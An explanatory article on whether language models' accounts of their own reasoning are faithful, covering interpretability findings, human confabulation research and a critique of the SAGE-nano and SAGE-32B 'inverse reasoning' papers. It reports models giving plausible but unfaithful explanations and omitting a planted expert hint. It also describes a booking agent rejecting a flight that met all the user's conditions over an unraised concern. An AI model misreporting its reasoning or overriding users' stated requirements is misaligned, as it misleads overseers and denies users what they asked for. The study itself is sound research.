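# Asking language models to reconstruct how they reached their answers

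## What it means to ask a model how it reached an answer

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Users ask them for reasons as well as answers, such as why the model changed a line of code or recommended one medical test over another. The model nearly always gives some explanation. Any statement a model makes about its own reasoning, confidence or internal state is a self-report. A self-report that comes after the answer and says why the model gave it is a post-hoc explanation. Several methods now build on these explanations, including a proposal called inverse reasoning, in which the model works back from a finished answer to why it reasoned as it did. All of these methods assume that the explanation has some connection with how the model actually reached its answer.

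A simple sum shows why the assumption needs checking. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, to answer 36+59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95.

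The researchers also examined the computation itself by replacing part of the network with an approximation built from more interpretable units, called features, and tracing which features drove which others. For this sum, they found two parallel paths. One made a rough estimate, in which features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with last digits and worked like a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The same features were active in the conversation where the model described carrying the 1.

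The reply is right that the 6 and the 9 settle the last digit, but nothing in the two paths corresponds to the carrying it describes. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add separately, as training adjusts the network until its sums come out right. They acknowledge that the tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are the successes, and that their approximation of the network does not match it exactly. This example shows that a model can give a fluent, sensible and wrong account of how it reached an answer, but not how often that happens.

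### What the model computes when it explains itself

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token in one layer after another. Attention layers move information between token positions, and the layers between them process each position separately. One run of this computation, called a forward pass, produces the next token, which is added to the input for the next run. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) abbreviates a forward pass as $x \to h \to y$, where $x$ is the input text, $h$ the hidden states and $y$ the output text.

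Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a great deal of it. A chain of thought is output text that becomes input for later passes, not a transcript of the activations. In the case of 36+59, the model wrote no chain of thought, so it computed the whole sum in hidden states and output only the answer.

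Asking a model "How did you get that?" starts a new computation. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) describes the explanation as another forward pass conditioned on the answer already given (strictly, one pass per token), and points out that this computation is not guaranteed to use the representation behind the original decision.

The explanation can still draw on the computation that produced the answer. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the mechanism. In each layer, the network turns every token's activations into three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares the current query with the keys of all the tokens so far and mixes their values according to how well the keys match the query. Earlier keys and values do not change, so the system stores them in the KV cache and adds a new pair at each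 step. When the model begins to explain its 95, it can attend to keys and values from the positions where it worked out that number. These are projections of the activations, not a full copy, but they can carry information that the visible words do not.

Experiments can test whether a model uses the earlier states held in its cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a pattern representing a concept, such as love or bread, to the activations of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked whether a concept had been injected. The visible text was identical with and without the injection, so only the cache could carry the difference. When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The probabilities were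 39.9% and 0.8% when the prompt included a document that explained how the cache carries earlier states forward and cited research on model introspection. The document lowered the accuracy of a larger Llama model. A model can therefore use its cache to detect an earlier injection, but it may not do so when asked an ordinary question about the past.

### Where an explanation can come from

When asked how it reached an answer, a model may just be reading the text it has already written. After a long chain of thought, it can summarize that text accurately. But anyone else with the transcript could write the same summary, and it will lack whatever the chain of thought left out.

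A self-report could instead be a readout of internal states, drawing on stored results of the computation that produced the answer. For the sum, a readout would have included a rough total near 92. The model would then have privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own states that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. Researchers disagree about how much more a report needs to count as introspection.

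The explanation may instead be a plausible guess from general knowledge. When the model was asked how it added 36 and 59, its output described carrying the 1. A person who had never seen the model's activations would give the same explanation if asked how anyone adds those numbers.

A single sentence can mix these sources, and its wording does not reveal which of them supplied it. Accuracy does not reveal the source either, since the same guess would have been true if Claude 3.5 Haiku had happened to add by the school method. Omissions are just as hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had favoured a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, yet in their explanations, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to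 it in at most 1.8% of items. The transcripts look the same whether the explaining computation never engaged the expert's verdict or used it without naming it.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what actually produced the answer, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader. The story about carrying the 1 is very plausible but not very faithful, even though the answer it accompanies is correct, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Conversely, "I guessed" may be entirely faithful but persuade nobody to trust the answer.

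### Monitoring, control and confidence

Proposals to make models examine their own reasoning often use the psychological term metacognition, which is usually defined as thinking about thinking. John Flavell brought the term into use in the 1970s, and Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later divided metacognition into monitoring and control. For example, a student is monitoring when she senses that she has not understood a chapter, and her decision to reread it is control. In a language model, a low confidence rating would come from monitoring, and a decision to recompute, look something up or decline to answer would be control.

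Research on language models borrows the word "metacognition" loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research and found no agreed definition for language models. Researchers often use the word for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. A reflective prompt, which instructs a model to examine its own reasoning, can produce a second attempt whether or not the model detected a problem with the first. Better answers after such a prompt are therefore weak evidence of better self-monitoring, which is a model's ability to judge its own reasoning and, above all, to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

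Researchers usually measure self-monitoring through confidence, and good confidence has two separate parts. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A model that claims 90% confidence on each of ten answers and gets six right has a calibration gap of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Where confidence varies, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

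$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the number of answers altogether.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

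The measures can disagree completely, as in this example with four invented models. Each model answers ten questions and gets six right, and each distinct confidence level has its own bin.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 80% on six answers (five right), 50% on the other four (one right) | 0.12 | 0.79 |

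The model that always says 60% has no calibration gap, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The model that says 95% or 85% has the worst ECE of the four, but a user who double-checked every answer below 90% would catch every mistake. ECE also depends on the bins. If that model's answers all fell into one bin, its ECE would be 0.31 instead of 0.37, so figures from studies with different binning are not strictly comparable.

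AUROC can shift with the difficulty of the task as well as with the quality of the monitoring. Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, and Liu and colleagues describe its measures among those now applied to language models. The quantity $d'$ measures how well the system performs the task, and meta-$d'$ measures, on the same scale, how well its confidence distinguishes right responses from wrong ones. The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ shows how much of the information behind the decisions reaches the confidence ratings. Under the theory's assumptions, a ratio of 1 means that none is lost.

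None of these numbers measures faithfulness. A model may sort its right answers from its wrong ones very well and still give a false account of how it reached them.

### Mistaken self-reports in people

Psychologists met the same problem with human subjects. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and then named products. The pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when students named a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Students who named Tide explained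 that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, without consulting any memory of the process. In one of their experiments, subjects read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including her looks and whether she had spilled coffee. The subjects then said how each detail had affected four judgments they made of her. Observers who never saw the file guessed these effects from one-line descriptions. Both groups were accurate about what influenced judgments of her intelligence, with correlations to the true effects of .94 for subjects and .98 for observers. On how much they liked her, the subjects' reports correlated −.31 with the true effects. Across the four judgments, the subjects' reports correlated with the observers' guesses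 at .77 to .99. The subjects had no visible advantage from having made the judgments themselves. A test of privileged access in a language model needs the same comparison with an outsider.

The paper reporting the stocking study concedes that people may have denied the role of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the results do not show that nobody could ever report such processes accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptical readings of the study are wrong about the target of introspection.

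Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, secretly changed the outcome that people were asked to explain. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. On six trials the experimenter showed them their choice again and asked for their reasons, but on three of those used a card trick to substitute the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the substituted face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons they gave for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion.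 Psychologists use the term confabulation for a sincere-sounding account made up to fit the outcome. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a similar result with a survey that secretly reversed people's moral opinions. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just stated.

Researchers now dispute how many of these people were really unaware. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out reluctance to speak up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran computerised versions with 64 people and found that pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything. Participants also failed to report mismatches they had detected, and the researchers concluded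 that people notice and keep quiet. The task involved no sleight of hand, and some of the pupil comparisons included as few as 11 people, so the finding does not transfer directly to the card trick. It still weakens the inference that people, or Eftekharizadeh's models, did not detect something because they did not report it.

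## Inverse reasoning as proposed, and the developers' own tests

A language model's explanation of its answer may be only a plausible guess, and a possible remedy is to base the explanation on records of the computation that produced the answer. Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system in *Thinking About Thinking* and called its method inverse reasoning. The system, SAGE-nano, is a language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) from the research lab SAGEA. It first writes a chain of thought and an answer in the usual way, then starts from the finished chain and writes an account of why it took those steps rather than others.

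For a question $x$ and reasoning steps $s_1$ to $s_n$, the system looks for

$$\text{Explanation} = \arg\max_e P(e \mid s_1,\dots,s_n, x, \mathcal{A})$$

where $e$ is an explanation and $\mathcal{A}$ stands for the alternative paths that the model implicitly considered. The formula picks the explanation with the highest probability. A model's probabilities come from its training, so the result depends heavily on which explanations the developers trained it to produce.

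### From question to explanation in SAGE-nano

SAGE-nano has three modules. The forward reasoning module, a stack of 24 layers, writes the chain of thought. It also records the hidden states at each step and the attention weights, which set how much each position draws on every earlier token. The inverse analysis layer searches these records for decision points, where the model might have continued differently. It gives each decision point a confidence score, a list of alternatives and a rationale. The explanation module turns these results into prose.

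To find out which tokens mattered at a given step, the inverse analysis layer multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{Significance}(t_j, i) = w_{i,j}\cdot \lvert\nabla_{h_i} L_i\rvert\cdot \text{Entropy}\bigl(P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, t_j)\bigr)$$

$w_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from step $i$ to token $t_j$. The gradient term measures how much a small change in the hidden state $h_i$ would affect $L_i$, the penalty for predicting step $i$ badly. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when only one next step is possible and rises as the probability spreads over more possible steps.

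Suppose the attention weight is 0.5 and the gradient term is 1. If two next steps are equally likely after the model reads the token, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and the significance is about 0.35. If the token makes one step 99% certain, the entropy falls to 0.06 and the significance to 0.03. The formula can therefore find places where the model was undecided, but it gives a low score to a token that made the next step nearly certain, which a user would most want to know about. The gradient term doesn't correct for this, because it is the same for every token at a given step.

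The pipeline keeps decision points that pass a threshold of 0.3, presumably on this significance score, although the published algorithm does not specify the quantity. It generates five alternatives for each point, computes a confidence value, writes an explanation and scores how consistent the explanation is with the original reasoning. If that score is below 0.8, the system revises the explanation once and returns it without scoring it again.

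Two of these steps allow confabulation. The pipeline generates the alternatives after the model has already answered, so an explanation may list options that played no part in the answer. The consistency check compares the explanation with the reasoning the model wrote down, so a false explanation can pass if it fits the written steps. For the equation 3x + 2 = 14, SAGE-nano wrote that it had considered direct substitution, algebraic isolation and graphical methods, and had rejected the graphical methods "for simplicity". Jha and colleagues report no record from the forward computation showing that the model considered a graphical method.

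The training objective has the same weakness. It adds three penalties:

$$L = L_R + \lambda_1 L_E + \lambda_2 L_C$$

The reasoning term $L_R$ penalises the model for giving low probability to the reasoning steps in its training data, and the explanation term $L_E$ does the same for the explanations in that data. The consistency term $L_C$ measures how much the probabilities the model gave its steps differ from probabilities reconstructed afterwards. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms.

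The training explanations were synthetic text generated from the model's own earlier outputs, plus about 25,000 explanations annotated by people. Annotators can recognise a sensible explanation of a solution, but they cannot directly see why the network produced that solution. The explanation term therefore rewards plausibility, much as ordinary training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe carrying the 1. Only the consistency term refers to the model's own behaviour, and it concerns which steps the model took, not why.

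### The dispute over attention as explanation

SAGE-nano relies on attention weights as evidence of what influenced each step, a use researchers had disputed for years. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace opened the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*, which studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Attention weights in these classifiers agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace could also often find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which suggests that the original weights were not the reason for the prediction.

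Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one input at a time, detached from the network that had learned to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention weights. A simple classifier guided by these new weights did worse than one guided by the originals, which showed that the original weights carried information. They also argued that a second explanation does not refute the first, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

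Jha and colleagues cite both papers for the point that attention weights need not correspond to a model's reasoning. They multiply the weights by a gradient and an entropy to try to get beyond raw attention, but the product still only correlates with influence. They don't report a direct test, which would block the model's attention to a supposedly significant token and check whether the step changes.

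### Accuracy figures that disagree

Jha and colleagues report 74.6% accuracy for SAGE-nano on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems. They also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributes. In the results below, explanations are rated out of 5, and "introspection" apparently means accuracy at identifying decision points.

| Configuration | AQUA-RAT | Explanation rating | Introspection |
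|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAGE-nano | 87.3% | 4.6 | 89.3% |
| Without inverse analysis | 82.1% | 3.4 | 62.7% |
| Without attention tracking | 84.6% | 3.9 | 71.2% |
| Without the metacognitive head | 85.2% | 4.1 | 78.5% |
| Without explanation generation | 86.8% | 2.1 | 87.9% |
| Forward reasoning only | 81.4% | 2.8 | 45.3% |

If these figures are right, the inverse analysis layer adds 5.2 points of accuracy and 1.2 points of explanation quality. But the full system scores 87.3% here and 74.6% in the main comparison, on what Jha and colleagues label the same benchmark. The lower score is below that of every ablated version, including the one with no inverse reasoning. The supplement uses 87.3% throughout, and Jha and colleagues do not explain the difference.

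The discrepancy also affects their comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. They write that SAGE-nano beats Claude by 5.2% on AQUA-RAT, but in their table Claude leads by 82.1% to 74.6%. SAGE-nano would lead by 5.2 points if it had scored 87.3%, so the text and the table may describe different sets of results. They also claim superior performance on all benchmarks, but in the table SAGE-nano leads Claude only on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, by 76.8% to 74.3%. Claude leads by 8.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by 6.3 on CommonsenseQA and by 5.9 on ARC, a set of school science questions.

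Even if the figures were consistent, the cause of the improvement would be unclear. The forward-only score of 81.4% matches the score Jha and colleagues report for the model before its final training stage, when it had not yet learned from any explanations. If both scores come from the same version of the model, the full system had 300 million more tokens of training as well as extra modules. The additional training might have improved its algebra without any inverse reasoning.

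One published failure case contains an error of its own. SAGE-nano was asked how many teams played in a tournament of 156 games in which every team played every other team once. It set up the right equation, $n(n-1)/2 = 156$, and answered 18. Jha and colleagues say that the model made an arithmetic error, but they also give 18 as the correct answer. The problem has no whole-number solution, because 18 teams play 153 games and 19 teams play 171. Good self-monitoring by the model or a careful review of the example would have caught this.

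### What the raters could judge

Fifteen PhD-level researchers rated the explanations from 1 to 5. SAGE-nano averaged 4.6 for preference, 4.7 for accuracy, 4.5 for completeness and 4.4 for clarity. The best of the other methods, ReAct, which interleaves reasoning with actions such as searches, averaged 3.6 for preference. The 92.1% human preference score in the abstract appears to be SAGE-nano's 4.6 out of 5 converted to a percentage (4.6/5 is 92%), not the share of comparisons in which people preferred its explanation.

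Under the rubric, raters scored accuracy by the "correctness of explanation relative to actual model behavior", which would have required knowing why the model took each step. Jha and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that such explanations "lack objective ground truth", and they do not describe giving raters any measurements from inside the network. Raters could compare an explanation with the written solution and their own idea of how people solve equations. The explanation for 3x + 2 = 14, with its three supposed approaches, received 4.8 for accuracy.

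The raters agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this does not show that they were right about the model. Raters who share a theory of how to solve an equation will agree on which explanation sounds accurate. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects and outside observers also agreed closely, even on the judgment where the subjects' reports were wrong.

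The choice of comparisons also favoured SAGE-nano. Two of the rival methods, LIME and SHAP, give numerical scores for the importance of parts of the input rather than explanations in sentences, so readers might prefer almost any fluent prose to them. The study did not include the obvious comparison, an ordinary language model asked to explain its answer, so the ratings cannot show that the records of attention and hidden states improved the explanations.

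The introspection scores have a similar problem. Jha and colleagues report 89.3% accuracy at identifying decision points, but they do not say how they determined the true ones. They also report 91.2% for confidence calibration without saying what the percentage measures. It is not an expected calibration error or an AUROC, so nobody can compare it with other work. Experiments that change part of the input and check whether the explanation reports its influence would not require raters to guess. Jha and colleagues ran no such experiments, although they warn that their explanations may seem plausible without reflecting the computation.

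### The hardware figures

Jha and colleagues say that they trained SAGE-nano in two weeks on twelve Mac Minis with Apple's M1 chip and 8 GB of memory each. The first stage processed 3 billion tokens in ten days. Training a transformer takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so this stage needed about

$$6 \times (4\times10^{9}) \times (3\times10^{9}) = 7.2\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

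That comes to 6.9 trillion operations a second for each of the twelve Mac Minis over ten days. Apple rated the M1's graphics processor at a peak of 2.6 trillion when it launched the chip in 2020. Jha and colleagues trained on this processor using Metal Performance Shaders, Apple's software for running computations on it. The reported schedule would therefore have required more than two and a half times the hardware's peak speed, and real training runs reach only part of the peak. Jha and colleagues also recomputed some activations to save memory, which adds to the work.

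The memory figures are also inconsistent. Four billion parameters at 4 bits each take 2 GB, but Jha and colleagues say the compressed model runs in 0.6 GB, which would leave 1.2 bits per parameter. They allot 0.2 GB to attention tracking, but their specification requires storing an attention weight and a gradient for every pair of tokens in each of the 32 heads in all 24 layers. At 16 bits per number, the record for a 1,000-token text would take about 3 GB unless the system discards most of it.

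The developers report the extra time for inverse reasoning as 14% in their efficiency table and conclusion, but as 40% in their list of limitations. In the supplement, generation slows from 18.2 to 14.3 tokens per second, or 27% more time per token.

Some of these contradictions could be editing mistakes, for instance if results from several versions of the model ended up in one manuscript, but the training speed is harder to explain this way. No one appears to have independently replicated SAGE-nano, and its developers do not appear to have published a reply about these discrepancies. The paper is useful for describing what inverse reasoning would involve, but its numbers are not good evidence that the method works.

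### A second meaning of inverse reasoning

In January 2026 the same group published a larger model and gave "inverse reasoning" a different meaning. In *SAGE-32B*, Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for agentic tasks, in which a model plans several steps, calls tools such as a database and recovers from errors. They define inverse reasoning as checking whether one can reconstruct the question from the reasoning and the conclusion. This is a form of backward verification, which other researchers had already tried with prompts alone.

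Suppose three pens cost £2 and a customer wants the price of twelve. SAGE-nano's method would have the model explain why it chose to scale up from groups of three. SAGE-32B's method would be to try to recover the three pens, the £2 and the twelve from the working. If the twelve can't be recovered, the working probably leaves out part of the question. This can be a useful check on an answer, but it doesn't show why the model reasoned as it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 would do well on this check, because both numbers can be recovered from the school method it describes, even though the network did not add them that way.

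A trace that restates the whole question can also pass even if it then makes a mistake, because the question is still easy to recover. Jha and colleagues' theorem links a lower limit on error to how much information the plan contains about the question, but copying the question into the plan maximises that information without any reasoning. For a problem with one correct answer, the limit is also zero or below, so it rules out no level of error.

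SAGE-32B computes its check with a second output layer, called the inverse head. The Inverse Consistency Score (ICS) should be high when this head can recover the question. But in the published sample code, the head averages the internal states of all the reasoning tokens and predicts only which tokens occur in the question and how often. "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Ann" contain exactly the same words, so this version could not distinguish them. According to a comment in the code, the averaging is a simplification, and the full system may do better.

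The sample code has a less obvious flaw. During training, the network processes the question before the reasoning, so its states at the reasoning tokens can contain information about the question that the written reasoning lacks. The head could learn to recover the question from those states even when the reasoning omits something important. When the code later computes the ICS, it encodes the reasoning without the question, so the head no longer has that extra information.

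The formula for choosing among candidate plans appears to contain a sign error:

$$E(z) = -\log P_\theta(z\mid x) + \lambda\,\text{ICS}(z)$$

Jha and colleagues call $E$ an energy, and systems that use energies normally choose the lowest. The first term is correctly lower for more plausible plans, but the second is lower for plans that reconstruct the question badly. If two equally plausible plans have a first term of 2, and one has an ICS of −1 and the other a worse ICS of −5, then with $\lambda = 1$ their energies are 1 and −3, and the system would choose the worse plan. Choosing the highest energy instead would favour implausible plans. A minus sign before $\lambda$ would fix the formula, and the mistake may be only in the formula as written in the paper.

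### What the backward check added

On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, SAGE-32B scored 78.9% with a single answer per problem, below the 82.3% of the Qwen model in the same table. It scored 91.8% in its reasoning mode, for which Jha and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem, filtered them with the reconstruction check and took a majority vote. They compared that score with those of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, which gave only one answer per problem.

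The developers also ran a fairer comparison, in which a plain vote over 32 answers, without the check, scored 88.4%. Voting accounts for 9.5 of the 12.9 points that SAGE-32B gained over its single answers, and the check for 3.4. If they used MATH-500, the 500-problem version named in their abstract, 3.4 points is 17 problems. They report a standard deviation of 0.38 points over five runs, which makes a lucky run unlikely but does not cover the uncertainty from having only 500 problems. On three of the other five benchmarks in the table, the reasoning mode scored slightly lower than the standard mode.

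The ablation showed larger gains on AgentBench, a test of multi-step tool use. Without the critique step, success fell from 64.2% to 51.5% on operating-system tasks and from 78.0% to 72.1% on database tasks. But the critique step also gives the model another attempt and more computing time. Testing a version that retried at random, or retried every step, would show whether the benefit came from detecting errors or just from trying again. On AgentBench overall, the reasoning mode took an average of 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the fast mode.

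A booking example shows how loosely the developers use their own term. The user wants a flight from New York to London for at most $800, on a Star Alliance airline, with a layover under two hours. The model finds a United flight for $750 with a one-hour layover, which meets every condition. The metacognitive head scores it 0.12, a fail, because an hour may be too short to change planes. The model then finds a discount code and books a direct flight for $765. That may be good advice, but the objection rested on a concern the user had not raised, and a reconstruction check would have given no grounds for rejecting the first flight.

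### The cost of false alarms

Jha and colleagues also give a formula for how much a check should reduce errors. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a step is wrong, $\alpha$ the chance that the check detects a wrong step, and $\epsilon_{\text{retry}}$ the chance that a second attempt is wrong. The error rate after checking is then

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon(1-\alpha) + \epsilon\,\alpha\,\epsilon_{\text{retry}}$$

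The final error rate is the sum of the errors that the check misses and those that it catches but the retry fails to fix. With an initial error rate of 0.10, a detection rate of 0.6 and a retry error rate of 0.10, the final rate is 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.046, so the check appears to remove more than half the errors.

The formula leaves out correct steps that the check wrongly rejects. Jha and colleagues define the specificity $\beta$, the share of correct steps that the check accepts, but never use it in the calculation. Each false alarm makes the model redo a correct step, and the new attempt may be wrong. That adds another term:

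$$(1-\epsilon)(1-\beta)\,\epsilon_{\text{retry}}$$

At a specificity of 0.9, false alarms add 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.009, for a total of 0.055. At 0.5, they add 0.045, for a total of 0.091, so the check achieves almost nothing. The differences grow over a long task. The table shows the chance of completing 20 steps without an error, assuming errors at different steps are independent.

| Check | Error per step | All 20 steps correct |
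|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 12% |
| Detection 0.6, no false alarms | 0.046 | 39% |
| Detection 0.6, specificity 0.9 | 0.055 | 32% |
| Detection 0.6, specificity 0.5 | 0.091 | 15% |

When retries are exactly as error-prone as first attempts, the check helps only if $\alpha > 1-\beta$, meaning that it is more likely to flag a wrong step than a correct one. With a detection rate of 0.6, the specificity must exceed 0.4. A check that flags steps at random gives no benefit, however many errors it catches.

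Jha and colleagues assume that retries do better than first attempts because the model can read the critique. That is reasonable when the critique is right, but a critique of a correct step may push the model towards a mistake. If retries after false alarms fail 30% of the time instead of 10%, the total at a specificity of 0.9 rises from 0.055 to 0.073. Jha and colleagues report neither the detection rate nor the specificity of their check, so their results don't show where SAGE-32B would fall in the table.

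### Release and origins of SAGE-32B

Other researchers could measure those rates if they had the model, but the statements about its release conflict. In the abstract of the SAGE-32B paper, the developers give an address for the weights and say they are releasing them. Near the end, they say they are withholding the full weights because of the risk of misuse in cyberattacks. A mirrored copy of the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, SAGEA's *SAGE-2.4-Actus OSS*, lists the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but users must request access and wait for a manual review.

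The page's instructions also may not give users the system that the paper describes. They load SAGE-32B with standard software as an ordinary Qwen2 model, which has no inverse head. Users turn on inverse reasoning by adding the sentence "Enable inverse reasoning mode." to the prompt. The sample code for switching automatically between fast and slow modes checks the request for words such as "solve" and "calculate", whereas in the paper the switch depends on the model's uncertainty. A test run this way would probably measure the effect of a prompt and the model's training, with no reconstruction score involved.

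One line of the sample code contains a second switch, "Enable deep thinking subroutine." According to the page for *cogito-v1-preview-qwen-14B*, the same sentence turns on extended thinking in models from Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company. Much of the other wording on the two pages is also nearly identical. Deep Cogito announced its models in April 2025, nine months before the SAGE-32B paper. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes starting from Llama and Qwen models and training them by iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model uses extra computation to find better answers and then learns to produce them directly. SAGEA uses almost the same name for its own training method.

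Two headline scores match as well. VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* reports that Deep Cogito's 32-billion-parameter model scored 90.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 91.8% on MATH, both in reasoning mode. Jha and colleagues report 90.20% and 91.78% for SAGE-32B and do not mention Deep Cogito among their sources. Two matching scores and some shared text do not prove that SAGEA reused Deep Cogito's model or results, since models built on the same base can perform alike and developers often copy page templates. Anyone with access to both sets of weights could compare them directly.

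## Benchmark trials of reflective and backward prompts

Anyone can add a reflective prompt to an existing model without retraining it, so these prompts are much easier to test than a system like SAGE-nano. Most trials compare benchmark scores with and without the added instruction. A higher score could also come from longer reasoning, extra attempts or a clearer statement of the task, so a fair trial must rule these out to show that self-monitoring improved.

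### Metacognitive prompting

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, proposed a prompt that takes the model through five stages:

1. Clarify its understanding of the text.
2. Make a preliminary judgment.
3. Critically assess that judgment, and reconsider it if unsure.
4. Give a final decision and the reasons for it.
5. Rate its confidence from 0 to 100% and explain the rating.

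The model receives all five instructions at once and writes a single response. In one example, it has to decide whether a question about the world's most beautiful beaches paraphrases one about the most beautiful beach. The model first writes that one question is about several beaches and the other about one, then decides on reflection that the difference is unimportant and gives its confidence as 95%.

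Wang and Zhao tried the prompt on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, using 600 questions from each of ten language-understanding datasets. Average scores were 4.8% to 6.4% higher, in relative terms, than when the models were told to think step by step. The gains were especially large for labelling EU laws by subject, where GPT-4's score rose from 37.4 to 43.8 out of 100. When the prompts also included five solved examples, the five-stage prompt beat a majority vote over ten chains of thought by 2.2% to 3.5%, although voting used ten times as many responses. However, Wang and Zhao reported the best result from several runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The models are also several generations old.

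### Working backwards from an answer

Backward verification uses the proposed answer to recover something the question already states. To check whether 4 solves 3x + 2 = 14, one can hide the 14 and ask the model what 3x + 2 equals when x is 4. It should get 14, which matches the question. A proposed answer of 5 would give 17, which does not match.

Yixuan Weng and colleagues introduced a version called self-verification in 2022. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) describes the method as generating several candidate answers, hiding conditions in the question, and scoring each candidate by how well the model can recover them. In 2023, Tianci Xue and colleagues proposed reversing the chain of thought (RCoT), in which the model reconstructs the entire problem from its solution and compares it with the original. For example, if the solution overlooked a discount, the reconstructed problem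 should lack it too, and the model can use the difference as feedback.

Weisen Jiang and colleagues combined backward checks with voting in a method called forward-backward reasoning (FOBAR), also from 2023. It scores each candidate answer $a$ by

$$P(a) \propto P_{\text{forward}}(a)^{\alpha}\,P_{\text{backward}}(a)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $P_{\text{forward}}$ is the share of sampled solutions that gave this answer, $P_{\text{backward}}$ is the answer's share of the successful backward checks, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose three of five solutions to the equation give 5 and two give 4, but 90% of the successful checks support 4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the answer 4 scores √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60 and the answer 5 scores √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24, so the backward checks overrule the majority.

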